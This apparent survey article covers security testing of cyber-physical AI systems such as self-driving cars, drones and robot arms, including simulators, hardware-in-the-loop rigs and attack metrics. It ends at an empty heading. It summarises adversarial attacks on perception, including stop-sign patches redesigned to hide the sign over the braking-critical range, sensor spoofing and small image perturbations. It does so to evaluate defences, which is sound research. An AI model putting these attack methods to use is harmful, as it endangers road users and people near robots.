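# Evaluating the Security of Cyber-Physical AI Systems: Simulators, Hardware-in-the-Loop Testbeds and Metrics

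## The robot, the attack and the defence under test

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include drones, self-driving cars, warehouse robots and water treatment plants. Engineers use the word "plant" for the physical thing under control together with its surroundings. Learned models, which engineers train on data instead of writing out as rules, now do much of the processing between sensing and control, and an attacker can reach them through the sensors, the software or the network. Researchers have proposed many defences, many of which are also learned models. To evaluate a defence, they run the system under deliberate attack, once with the defence and once without, and measure what the plant does.

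Such tests draw on two older disciplines, safety and security. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that act on learned models, describes the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and accidents and security deals with deliberate attacks. The two overlap in a machine that moves, because an attacker's laser and an unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle. Security evaluations therefore measure safety outcomes, such as collisions or metres past a stop line, but with an attacker who can choose the worst moment.

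### One cycle of the loop

A car that drives itself using a camera approaches a stop sign. The camera records an image, and a perception model finds the objects in it, labels them and estimates their distances. A tracker links these detections to those from earlier images, so the car does not lose track of the sign if the model misses it in one image. A prediction model estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds, and a planner computes a path, which here ends at the stop line. A controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, and the next image shows the sign from a slightly different position.

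Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (a "systematization of knowledge", or survey paper in security research), find much the same architecture in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, but with controllers that run at different speeds. A drone has to stabilise itself constantly, so in PX4, a common autopilot program, its lowest-level controller runs about 400 times a second, while the controllers that follow the flight path run 100 to 250 times a second.

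A run is a closed loop when the system's actions change what its sensors read next. Recorded video can't provide this, because the next frame is the same whatever the model outputs. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that errors under attack can cascade in a closed loop, because each output shapes later inputs. They test driving models in a simulator at 20 steps a second. At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h moves about 0.7 m between images, so a wrong brake command has already changed the scene when the next image arrives.

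A false sensor reading can have a physical effect indirectly, while other errors disappear before they have any. Zhang and colleagues examine a phantom car in the data of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. To force an emergency stop directly, the phantom has to appear very close, and faking an object within 5 m of a modern sensor is difficult. A moving phantom at medium range can have the same effect indirectly. The tracker registers it as a vehicle, the prediction model extends its path into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard.

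Some systems have no separate stages to trace. The two driving models that Sahu and colleagues attack are end-to-end, meaning they map raw sensor data directly to a driving output. A vision-language-action (VLA) model similarly turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. With such models, a defender has no intermediate list of objects to check.

### Where an attacker can enter

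The survey *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars by the attacker's point of entry. An attacker can alter the physical surroundings, for example with a printed pattern on a stop sign or an oddly shaped object on the road, so that the camera accurately records a misleading scene. An attacker can also interfere with the sensors directly. Counterfeit satellite signals shift the position reading, false laser returns make obstacles appear or disappear in the car's view, and sound at the right pitch disturbs a camera's stabiliser and blurs the image. The third route is through software and networks. The sensors may measure correctly, but a compromised program changes the value before it reaches the next module, or someone has tampered with the training data so that the model malfunctions when a certain trigger appears.

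Attacks at both ends of this range have been carried out on real vehicles. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in 2020 made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles an hour by subtly changing a speed-limit sign. It also describes the remote hack of a moving Jeep Cherokee in 2015, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers have mostly studied attacks of the first kind. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, which covers papers from 2017 to 2021, 63.0% of the attacks worked through the physical scene, 27.8% through the sensor and 11.1% through software (a few fall into more than one category). These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they can't be used to predict what a criminal would try.

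A security test is only meaningful if its designers first write down a threat model, a description of what the attacker can reach, what they know and what they want. Access covers the entry points and how long the attacker can use them. The field distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a gray-box attacker lacks some of it, typically the models' weights, and a black-box attacker knows none of the internals. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues collected assume a white-box attacker. The attacker's goal may be to cause a crash, make the car break a traffic rule, leave it stuck in the road or steal location data.

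*REVIVE* (2026), a method for repairing the images of a vandalised camera, assumes an attacker who can cover or dirty one camera lens but cannot change the driving software, alter stored frames or touch any other sensor. The attacker aims to make the camera less useful by hiding or distorting the scene. If the repaired image looks doubtful, the car is designed to fall back on measures such as combining its other sensors, which is sound only as long as the attacker cannot reach those too.

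The hardest attack to include in a test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. A stealthy attack is kept small enough to avoid setting off an alarm. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues tried any form of adaptive attack. Good results in the other five show only that the defence stops attackers who do not know about it.

### Three kinds of learned defence

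A learned defence is a trained model that detects an attack, restores corrupted data or takes over control. "Detector" can mean either an object detector, which finds signs and pedestrians, or an attack detector, which looks for tampering.

AD², a system by Sahu and colleagues, detects attacks using two successive sets of images from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the three views with each other, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The design assumes that an attack tends to break the agreement between overlapping views or between successive moments. AD² labels the input as benign or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the picture. A separate component must then raise the alarm or stop the car. Because AD² is trained on these three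 attacks, a high score on them is weak evidence that it would detect a fourth kind.

Other methods restore or replace the corrupted data, so that the vehicle can carry on. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, protect the distance reading by which a small laboratory car brakes for a stop sign. A depth camera supplies a distance *d*. The LiDAR supplies a second distance *ℓ*, which the method first rescales to match the camera's. From the recent history of readings, a learned model proposes a repaired distance *d*_rep, and the brakes receive a blend:

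*d*_out = (1 − *w*) · *d* + *w* · *d*_rep

The weight *w* is 0 while the gap |*d* − *ℓ*| is below a lower threshold, which leaves the camera's reading unchanged. Above that threshold, *w* grows with the gap until it reaches 1 at an upper threshold. The gap is a form of residual, which usually means the difference between a system model's prediction and the sensor readings. Here, a second sensor's reading replaces the prediction.

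In trials on the real car, all 30 stops succeeded without an attack. When a patch covered the sign for up to three seconds, only 5 of 30 succeeded, and with the correction also running, 24 of 30 did. Tsai and colleagues describe ten runs per setting with two stops in each, which makes 20 stops, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the gain is large enough to hold despite the discrepancy. The trials tested only an attack on the camera, and the defence, which compares the camera with the LiDAR depth, depends on the attacker being unable to reach the LiDAR.

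*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a version of the same defence for drones. The mechanism compares the drone's control actions with its GPS readings. When the two are inconsistent, it replaces the readings with altitudes predicted from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height.

The last kind of defence changes the robot's command and leaves the data alone. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety filter: at every time step, the filter changes the model's proposed action as little as possible while keeping the robot within a set of safe states. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents one for simulated robot arms. Its novelty is that the user states the constraint in ordinary words, such as that the arm must avoid certain objects.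 A critic, which is a learned model that scores actions, estimates how safe the arm would remain if it carried out the proposed action and then did its best to avoid harm. An action that scores above a small margin goes ahead. Otherwise the filter draws a batch of alternatives, some from a policy trained for safety and some as small random variations on the original, and picks the one nearest to the original that scores above the margin.

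When the critic works from camera images, it uses the same images as the model it guards, so an attacker who corrupts them affects both at once. A security test of such a filter has to include that case. Filters can also cause failures when there is no attacker. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes how a correction can push the robot into situations absent from its training examples, where the model's next actions become unreliable. The arm then avoids the collision but fails to complete the task.

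### Levels, stages and the clock

Researchers can test any of these defences at two levels. Component-level evaluation measures one model's errors alone, such as the share of frames in which an object detector misses a sign. System-level evaluation measures what the whole vehicle or robot does in a closed loop. Tsai and colleagues did both. At the component level, their repaired distance had a root-mean-square error of 0.323 under strong corruption, against 0.503 for the forecasting model they built on. At the system level, they counted successful stops. *REVIVE* is explicitly limited to the component level. It tests whether a restored image can support object detection, not whether the vehicle can complete a manoeuvre safely. Results at the two levels can disagree, yet Shen and colleagues found some form of system-level evaluation in only about a quarter of the work they surveyed.

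Closed-loop tests vary in expense and danger. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) orders the stages of testing so that each drops an assumption made in the one before. Tests on recorded data come first and measure error rates on fixed inputs, without feedback. Simulation closes the loop, but errors in the simulated world can affect the results. Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, which drone projects call SITL, runs the deployed software on an ordinary computer against a simulated plant, exposing faults in how the components work together. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing adds the real controller or device, with its real timing and response to faults, while a computer simulates all or part of the plant in real time. A supervised field trial adds real operating conditions, with restricted authority and people ready to step in. After deployment, continuous monitoring shows how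 conditions drift from those of the tests.

Earlier test stages remain useful after later ones. Singh and colleagues give the examples that a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged, and that even a repeatable simulation cannot establish how fast a hardware relay responds. Later stages are also more dangerous. A delayed message that corrupts only a simulated state in SIL can reach a powered motor in HIL, so the rig needs an emergency stop that works independently of the learned controller. Some studies skip stages. Tsai and colleagues went from recorded data to a small indoor car, and Sahu and colleagues stayed in simulation because running the same range of scenarios on a real vehicle would have been expensive.

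Attack injection means deliberately altering the scene, a sensor signal, a message or a model during a test. At any stage from simulation onwards, evaluators describe the outcome with four quantities, all timed from attack onset, the moment when the alteration begins. To illustrate these with an invented example, suppose a car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s, and its normal braking, at 2.5 m/s², takes 20 m and 4 seconds. In one run the attack hides the stop sign. In the other it makes the measured distance to the line 2.9 m too long, just under the 3 m discrepancy that would set off the alarm.

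| Time after onset | Hidden sign | Shifted distance | What the evaluator reads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m from the line | 30 m from the line | The clock starts |
| 1.0 s | Braking is due and does not begin | Braking is due and does not begin | |
| 1.2 s | First alarm; a backup starts to brake with 18 m left | No alarm | Detection latency: 1.2 s for the hidden sign, no value for the shifted distance |
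| 1.3 s | Braking continues | Braking begins with 17.1 m left | |
| About 5.2 s | Car stands 2.0 m past the line | Car stands 2.9 m past the line | Safety impact: 2.0 m and 2.9 m; the 2.9 m is also the damage from an undetected attack |
| 60 s | Car reaches its destination | Car reaches its destination | Mission success, by the criterion fixed beforehand |

Detection latency is the time from attack onset to the first alarm. The acceptable latency depends on the plant. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protective relay in a power grid that works in 4-millisecond cycles, where a detector that must first collect 15 to 20 seconds of signal is useless inside the control loop. A detector that raises alarms constantly can also have a short latency, so latency should be reported with the mean time between false alarms, which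 is the average interval between alarms when there is no attack.

The damage from undetected attacks is the harm an attacker can do without triggering the alarm. In the example, the quiet attack carries the car further past the line than the crude attack of hiding the sign, so an evaluator who tried only the crude attack would miss this damage. In drone swarms, such damage can keep growing. In the simulations in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a covert attack on satellite navigation steadily widens the gap between the drones' reported and true positions, while a recovery method holds the error to about half a metre.

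Safety impact is the physical harm or loss of safety margin that the attack causes, whether or not an alarm went off. Mission success is whether the system completed its task, which depends on the criterion used. Both cars in the example succeeded if they only had to arrive within the time limit, but both failed if they also had to stop at every stop line. A car that braked at the first alarm and stayed stopped would have failed under either criterion without hurting anyone.

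## Why a fooled detector does not always mean a crash

Researchers who attack a car's object detector usually report only a score for the detector itself. But a car may still stop at a stop sign that its detector missed in one frame. The tracker, planner and brakes all act after the detector, and any of them may compensate for the error or make it worse. Researchers can only find out which by testing the whole system as it drives.

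### How many studies test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in 16 of 63 entries, or 25.4%. A paper that covers several components or defences has more than one entry. The share was only 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the component that researchers attack most. Shen and colleagues compared these figures with surveys of two neighbouring fields, where researchers had tested all of the surveyed drone attacks and 94% of the surveyed attacks on speech and speaker recognition at system level.

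The comparison with drones is imperfect. More than half of the drone attacks (53.8%) enter through software or networks, such as the radio link to the ground station, and researchers who hijack a radio link will naturally report what the drone did next. Attacks on cars mostly alter what a sensor picks up, so it is convenient for researchers to stop at the detector's error rate. Testing on real cars is also expensive. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving research car at about $250,000, not counting the cost of finding a test track or managing the risk of an experiment meant to cause a crash. Simulators are much cheaper, but researchers have to modify them before they can stage an attack.

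A later survey, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives only a partial update. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024. Of 9,748 results, they kept 21 that attacked a learned model in a vehicle and reported a failure of the vehicle itself. At least seven of the 21 date from 2023 or later, so researchers have kept adding system-level tests. All 21 concern cars or drones. The survey excluded the only two studies of autonomous ships because neither ran the autonomous system under attack.

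These 21 papers can't be converted into a percentage comparable to the 25.4%, because the survey also excluded papers for other reasons, such as where they were published or whether they attacked the sensor hardware instead of the model. Neither survey covers 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether system-level testing has become the norm.

### Three stop-sign attacks in a simulator

To show what component-level tests can miss, Shen and colleagues built PASS, a platform that lets researchers plug attacks and defences into a simulated car. They ran three well-known stop-sign attacks on it: ShapeShifter (2018), Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2, 2018) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB, 2019). All three change the sign's appearance so that the detector misses it. None of the stop-sign attack work in the survey had included a system-level test.

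The simulated car drove along a straight city road towards an intersection with a stop sign. Shen and colleagues combined five speeds, from 10 to 30 mph in steps of 5, with three times of day and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations. They tested each attack on the detector it was designed for and averaged the results over ten runs. They could not reproduce SIB, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign at the rate the original paper reports for each distance. Time of day and weather therefore had no effect on SIB, and its test covers only five distinct conditions, one for each speed.

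Each attack received two component-level scores: the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign within a given distance, and the share missed in the attack's best 50 consecutive frames. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, and its 50-frame score was close to 100% in every condition. RP2 and SIB also reached 100% on the 50-frame score at 10 mph but were less consistent at higher speeds. At 25 mph, for example, RP2 scored around 55%.

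The attacks had little effect on how the cars drove. RP2 and SIB caused no stop-line violations at any speed. ShapeShifter made the car drive past the sign at 10 mph, but at 15 mph and above the car stopped every time. Even the result at 10 mph depended on the car's design. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of the driving software, and the one that also looked up the sign in a stored map stopped at 10 mph too.

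### What the tracker remembers

The main reason is the tracker, which keeps a running record, or track, of where each object is. In this software, the detector and the tracker run 20 times a second. Once the detector has found the sign in four frames, which takes 0.2 seconds, the tracker opens a track, and the planner relies on that track from then on. The tracker deletes the track only after 40 missed frames in a row, or 2 seconds, and a single detection resets the count. If the track still exists when the car reaches its braking distance, the planner starts to slow the car.

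To make the car lose track of a sign it has already detected, an attack therefore has to hide the sign for 2 uninterrupted seconds before the car needs to brake. At 10 mph, the car covers about 9 m in 2 seconds and starts braking about 3 m before the line, so the attack only has to hide the sign from 12 m away, which ShapeShifter can do. At 30 mph, the car covers 27 m in 2 seconds and, with the gentle braking that Shen and colleagues assumed, starts to slow about 26 m before the line. The attack would have to start hiding the sign about 53 m away, but ShapeShifter hides it in only about 70% of frames even within 30 m.

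Because an attack needs an unbroken run of misses, a high average score is also less impressive than it looks. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attack that fools the detector 98% of the time may still fail to affect the tracker. Under their own settings, and if frames are independent, a detector with a 98% miss rate has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of missing 40 frames in a row. In the other 55% of such stretches, the detector finds the sign at least once and the count restarts. The 50-frame score is closer to what the tracker responds to, but it uses the attack's best stretch wherever it falls, including the last few metres, when the car is already stopping.

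The tracker's memory protects the car only against attacks that hide objects. With the same settings, a false object gets a track after four frames, and the track lasts another 2 seconds after the object vanishes. One attack in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues briefly projects images of people and traffic signs onto the road, and cars respond as if they were real. For that kind of attack, a component-level score that averages over many frames could understate the danger.

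### Detection rates from a real road

The three attacks might have failed because a simulator draws signs badly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reduced this concern by measuring detector errors on a real road. They printed full-size stop signs carrying published attacks, stood them at the roadside, and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m away. They ran four common detectors on the video, with at least 400 frames for each of nine distance bands, and recorded how often each detector found the sign.

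They then used these rates in a simulator. At each step the simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the software randomly dropped it at the rate the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The rest of the car was closer to a real product, with a planner from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software and speed control of the type used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

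None of the attacks caused a violation at any speed, although they hid the sign in 45% of frames on average, and the most effective, RP2, hid it in 71.2%. Ten runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about one in four, but luck is unlikely to explain the same result across five pairs of attack and detector.

Wang and colleagues also published detection rates by distance, which show how weak some of the attacks were at the distances that mattered. The table gives the share of frames in which two of the detectors found the sign.

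| Distance to the sign | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 attack | YOLO v3, clean sign | YOLO v3, SIB attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 0% |

The 71.2% for RP2 mostly reflects YOLO v2's short range rather than the attack. It is an average over all nine distance bands, including those beyond 25 m, where YOLO v2 never found the attacked sign. But YOLO v2 is an old detector that can't find an untouched stop sign beyond 20 m either. Averaged in the same way, it missed the clean sign in 66.4% of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

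The SIB attack on YOLO v3 shows how a tracker can compensate for missed detections. A car braking hard from 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so it must detect the sign before it gets closer than that. Between 20 and 15 m, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the car takes about seven pictures in that stretch, and the chance of missing the sign in all seven is less than one in a million. The attack worked much better between 25 and 20 m, where it cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2%, but the car still had time to detect the sign after that. The tracker had the sign in memory before the car reached its braking distance, and the car stopped.

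Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to take the vehicle into account. The new versions aimed to hide the sign throughout what they call the system-critical range, from the farthest point where the detector would normally find the sign to the braking distance. The violation rate, which had been zero, rose by around 70 percentage points on average.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances (old → new) | Frames missed, critical range (old → new) | Violations with the new design at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
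|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% / – / – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% / 100% / – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

FTE is a stop-sign attack from 2022. The 10% in the last row required extra tuning. The dashes mark speeds that Wang and colleagues left out because the car sometimes ran even the clean sign. Those violations seem inconsistent with their earlier results, which list no violations with a clean sign at any of the three speeds, and they suggest that the weakest detector was close to failing without an attack.

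The average score would have ranked these attacks wrongly. The original RP2 attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid it in 62.3% and made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph. The scores for the critical range (33.1% and 57.4%) rank them correctly, although the comparison is rough because the detectors and speeds differ. An evaluator who can only run a component-level test would learn more by restricting it to that range than by adding frames from every distance.

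In this study faster cars were more vulnerable, whereas ShapeShifter had worked only on the slowest car, because the two attacks were strong at different distances. ShapeShifter hid the sign at close range, which matters only if the car is slow enough to brake late. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 m but in only 4.3% between 10 and 15 m. A car at 35 mph has to begin braking at about 20 m, when its detector has barely detected the sign. At 25 mph it can wait until about 10 m, by which time the sign is plainly visible. The worst speed depends on the attack, so an evaluator has to test several.

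### When the car does fail

The zero violation rates depend on the car as much as on the attack. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of the original FTE attack at 35 mph with different brakes and trackers. With hard braking, at 6 m/s², there were still no violations. With gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of trials when the tracker dropped objects after six missed frames, and in 50% when it dropped them after five. Gentle braking has to start about 36 m from the sign instead of 20 m, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost completely. The same attack on the same detector can therefore look harmless or serious depending on the braking and tracker settings, which many papers never mention. The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of trials across all the settings.

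Attacks that hide pedestrians were more likely to cause a driving failure than attacks that hide stop signs. Wang and colleagues ran a similar simulator test on an existing attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. Without any redesign, it led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and in every run at 30 and 35 mph with the oldest detector. With YOLO v5, the collision rate ranged from 0% at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph. A redesigned version raised the average to 82%. The stop-sign studies therefore support only the narrow claim that nobody can tell from the component-level score which attacks will cause harm, not the broader one that attacks on detectors rarely matter outside the laboratory.

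The replay may make the car look safer than it is, because the software decided separately for each frame whether to drop the detection. On a real road, consecutive frames look almost the same, so misses are likely to come in clusters, which cause a tracker to lose the sign. A real car could therefore lose the sign more often than the simulated one, even with the same average miss rate. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown the effect on a real self-driving car, and that commercial systems such as Tesla's may behave differently from the software they assembled.

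### Small errors that add up

Component-level tests can also underestimate an attack. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes SlowTrack, an attack that floods a car's camera software with false objects so that it takes longer to process each image. It led to crashes in 95% of cases. A test that checks only whether the detector's answers are right, and not when they arrive, could miss this danger.

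Errors can also accumulate over many small actions, as they do in *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026), a study of attacks on robot arms controlled by world-action models. These models work like VLA models but also learn to predict how the scene will look next. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it, looks again and plans the next sequence. Each time the robot looked, the attack changed the camera image by at most about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It left the instruction, the model and the scene unchanged.

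The attack lowered the success rates of all three models tested on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as picking up objects and putting them in the right place, with 20 attempts at each task. The most vulnerable model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%, and the other two fell from 98.1% to 61.5% and from 98.4% to 66.1%. On RoboTwin, a second set of 50 tasks, the same attack lowered success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

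In one recorded attempt, the robot had to grasp and place several objects in order while under attack. It started sensibly and moved to the right area, but then its movements drifted, it knocked over nearby objects, and it failed to grip the second object. No single early movement would have looked like a failure to an observer. At each replanning step, Li and colleagues measured how far the attacked plan differed from the plan the model would have made with a clean image. The differences persisted throughout the run, and their total was much larger in failed attempts than in successful ones. Part of that gap may arise because a robot that fails usually keeps trying until its time runs out, so it has more steps over which to accumulate differences. The recorded attempt is therefore clearer evidence that small errors can compound.

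Feedback helps the robot too, because a robot that looks again after every few movements can correct small mistakes. One variant of the attack also tried to keep the model's predictions of the scene looking normal. Under this variant, one model's success rate was 97.3%, almost the same as with no attack, when the changes were one sixth of the standard size. It was 63.0% at the standard size and zero at a little over three times that size. How large a mistake the robot can correct depends on how precise the task is and how often the robot looks, and an evaluator can't determine it from the size of the error in a single action.

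In the closed-loop tests, random noise brought two of the models down to 71.0% and 75.2%, and a targeted attack of the same strength took them to 61.5% and 66.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from the models' general sensitivity to disturbed images, and the targeting added 9 or 10 points. Li and colleagues describe the random noise as much weaker, which is fair as a comparison of attacks but understates how fragile the models are without any attacker. A defence that only recognises targeted changes would leave much of this fragility in place.

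An overall success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Under attack, the most vulnerable model had a success rate of 25% or less on 42.5% of the LIBERO tasks, but did much better on others. An operator would treat a robot that is useless on two fifths of its tasks very differently from one that fails some of the time on every task, even if their averages were the same.

Li and colleagues did not try the attacks on a physical robot, because the search for harmful movements could have led to collisions or dropped objects that nobody could bound in advance. The simulator also gave the attack more time than a real arm would. Against one of the models, the attack took between 2.6 and 28.7 seconds to alter the image for a single planning step, depending on how thoroughly it searched. Li and colleagues note that their code was not optimised for speed, but at that pace a real arm would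 have to pause while the attack ran.

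## How coupled simulators work

A coupled simulator connects two programs, one that models the physical world and one that contains the robot's software. They exchange data in small steps called ticks. What we can learn from a test depends partly on what happens within a tick and which program waits for the other. In the attack on robot arms, the simulator's clock stopped while the attack computed, so the attack had as much time as it needed.

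### One tick in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that draws its streets with Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. A server program runs the simulated world, and a client program reads the sensors and sends commands to the car. At 20 ticks a second, each tick moves the world forward by 0.05 seconds.

At the start of the tick, the physics engine takes the car's latest steering, throttle and brake commands, computes the forces on the wheels and body, and moves the car. Forces change too quickly for a single step of 0.05 seconds, so the engine divides the tick into substeps. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* guide for version 0.9.9, a substep lasts at most about 0.0167 seconds and a tick has at most six. A tick of 0.05 seconds therefore needs three substeps, and physics becomes unreliable in any tick longer than 0.1 seconds. Later versions let users change these limits.

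Sensor models then turn the new state of the world into readings. For a camera, the graphics engine draws the scene from the camera's position. For a LiDAR, the simulator traces straight lines outwards and records the distance at which each one hits a surface. An inertial sensor's reading is the car's computed acceleration and rotation, usually with some random noise added.

These models leave out much of the physics inside a real sensor. Tracing a line does not simulate the laser pulse that an attacker would imitate, so an evaluator has to alter the finished readings or add a model of the missing physics. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes a prototype that includes such models, for a car with automatic emergency braking. According to the paper, no earlier simulator of autonomous systems was known to include them.

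Attacks that work through the scene are easier to simulate, because the simulator can draw a printed pattern like any other surface. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) took a T-shirt pattern that makes a detector mistake its wearer for a bird and put it on a simulated pedestrian in CARLA. The detector again reported a bird, with 98% confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions. A new pattern designed inside CARLA worked from a greater distance and various positions. An attack tuned to a simulator's graphics can therefore look stronger there than one from the real world.

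Next, a bridge passes the readings to the driving software. Many robots use ROS 2, a set of tools that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. CARLA (2025) added built-in ROS 2 messaging and time synchronisation in version 0.9.16. The driving software processes the readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands, which the physics engine uses in the next tick.

According to CARLA's documentation, data from sensors that run on the graphics card, mostly cameras, usually arrives a couple of frames late. At 50 km/h and 20 ticks a second, a car travels 1.4 m in two frames. A defence that compares camera and LiDAR distances, such as the one by Tsai and colleagues, could then find a gap of 1.4 m with no attacker present. An evaluator has to match the readings by timestamp before comparing them.

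### Gazebo with a drone's flight stack

Drone researchers often pair Gazebo, an open-source robotics simulator, with a flight stack, an autopilot program such as PX4 or ArduPilot. In software-in-the-loop tests, Gazebo simulates the drone and its surroundings.

In each tick, Gazebo computes the effect of rotor thrust, gravity, wind and any contact with obstacles, and moves the drone. Gazebo's sensor models then produce accelerometer, gyroscope and satellite-position readings, plus images if the drone has a camera. A bridge passes these to PX4, which estimates the drone's position and tilt, compares them with the planned route and returns a speed for each motor. Gazebo uses these speeds in the next tick. Ticks typically last only a few milliseconds because a drone can lose its balance much faster than a car can leave its lane.

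*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate program for avoiding obstacles. PX4 sends this program the next point on the route as three coordinates and a heading. The program checks the point against obstacles in the camera's view and returns a safer one if necessary. PX4 logs both points, along with the sensor readings and motor commands, so an evaluator can trace where an error entered.

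In about 5,000 simulated flights, Khatiri and colleagues had to account for differences between runs of the same test. Flight paths sometimes differed considerably, and some tests passed in one run and failed in another, mostly in difficult scenarios. An evaluator who compares one flight under attack with one normal flight therefore can't tell whether the attack caused the difference.

ArduPilot connects to Gazebo through a plugin that runs inside the simulator. Gazebo supplies the drone's true motion, and ArduPilot's own simulation code uses it to compute several of the sensor readings, including the satellite position. An evaluator has to falsify that position at a different point than with PX4.

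### Robot arms in LIBERO

LIBERO, the task suite on which Li and colleagues attacked robot arms, gets its physics from MuJoCo, an engine that handles contact between a gripper and an object well. LIBERO adds the tasks, each with a written instruction, a scene with fixed sets of starting positions, and human demonstrations for training. A program tests for success using the simulator's record of where the objects are, for example by checking whether a bowl is on a plate. Two laboratories can therefore run the same task from the same starting positions and count successes in the same way.

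In each tick, the model receives camera images and the arm's position and returns a small movement, which MuJoCo simulates. The simulated world advances only when the model supplies a movement. A VLA model that takes half a second per decision therefore gets the same score as one that takes a hundredth of a second, if they choose the same movements.

### Simulated time and real time

A simulator keeps its own clock, and one simulated second can take more or less than a real second to compute. With a fixed step, every tick advances the clock by the same amount. With a variable step, which is CARLA's default, each tick advances the clock by the time the computer took to compute it. A busy computer therefore takes longer steps, so the accuracy of the physics varies between runs. According to CARLA's documentation, small rounding errors also accumulate under a variable step and prevent an exact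 replay.

The evaluator also chooses whether the simulator waits for the robot's software. In lockstep, which CARLA calls synchronous mode, the simulator waits for a signal from the client before computing each tick. With a free-running clock, it continues whether or not the software has finished. CARLA's documentation recommends lockstep with a fixed step for precise work. Lockstep with a variable step is the worst combination, because the time spent waiting lengthens the next step, possibly past the 0.1-second limit.

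Lockstep makes tests easier to repeat. The project's blog post *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021) announced fully deterministic physics in synchronous mode, meaning identical commands produce identical motion. The driving software can still vary between runs, for example when two of its programs finish in a different order.

PX4 normally runs in lockstep with its simulator. According to PX4's *Gazebo Simulation*, the bridge sets PX4's clock at every simulation step, and users cannot switch this off. A powerful desktop can then run a flight at 6 to 10 times real speed, and a laptop at 3 to 4 times.

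*Lockstep implementation in Gazebo*, a forum post about simulating a fleet of drones in Gazebo Garden, contradicts this. It reports that there was no lockstep and that PX4 fell out of sync with Gazebo as the number of drones grew. The post may describe an older version of the bridge. Two programs can also share a clock without waiting for each other to finish. An older PX4 guide describes real mutual waiting, but with Gazebo Classic, the predecessor of today's Gazebo. Anyone who simulates many drones at once should check the timestamps in the logs.

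Lockstep also lets researchers run tests on slow computers. *PX4 Lockstep Mode*, a guide for the drone simulator Project AirSim, describes a clock that advances with each sensor update sent to PX4, so PX4 receives evenly spaced readings however long the simulator takes to compute them. But lockstep can hide the delay of a slow model.

### A slow model under two clocks

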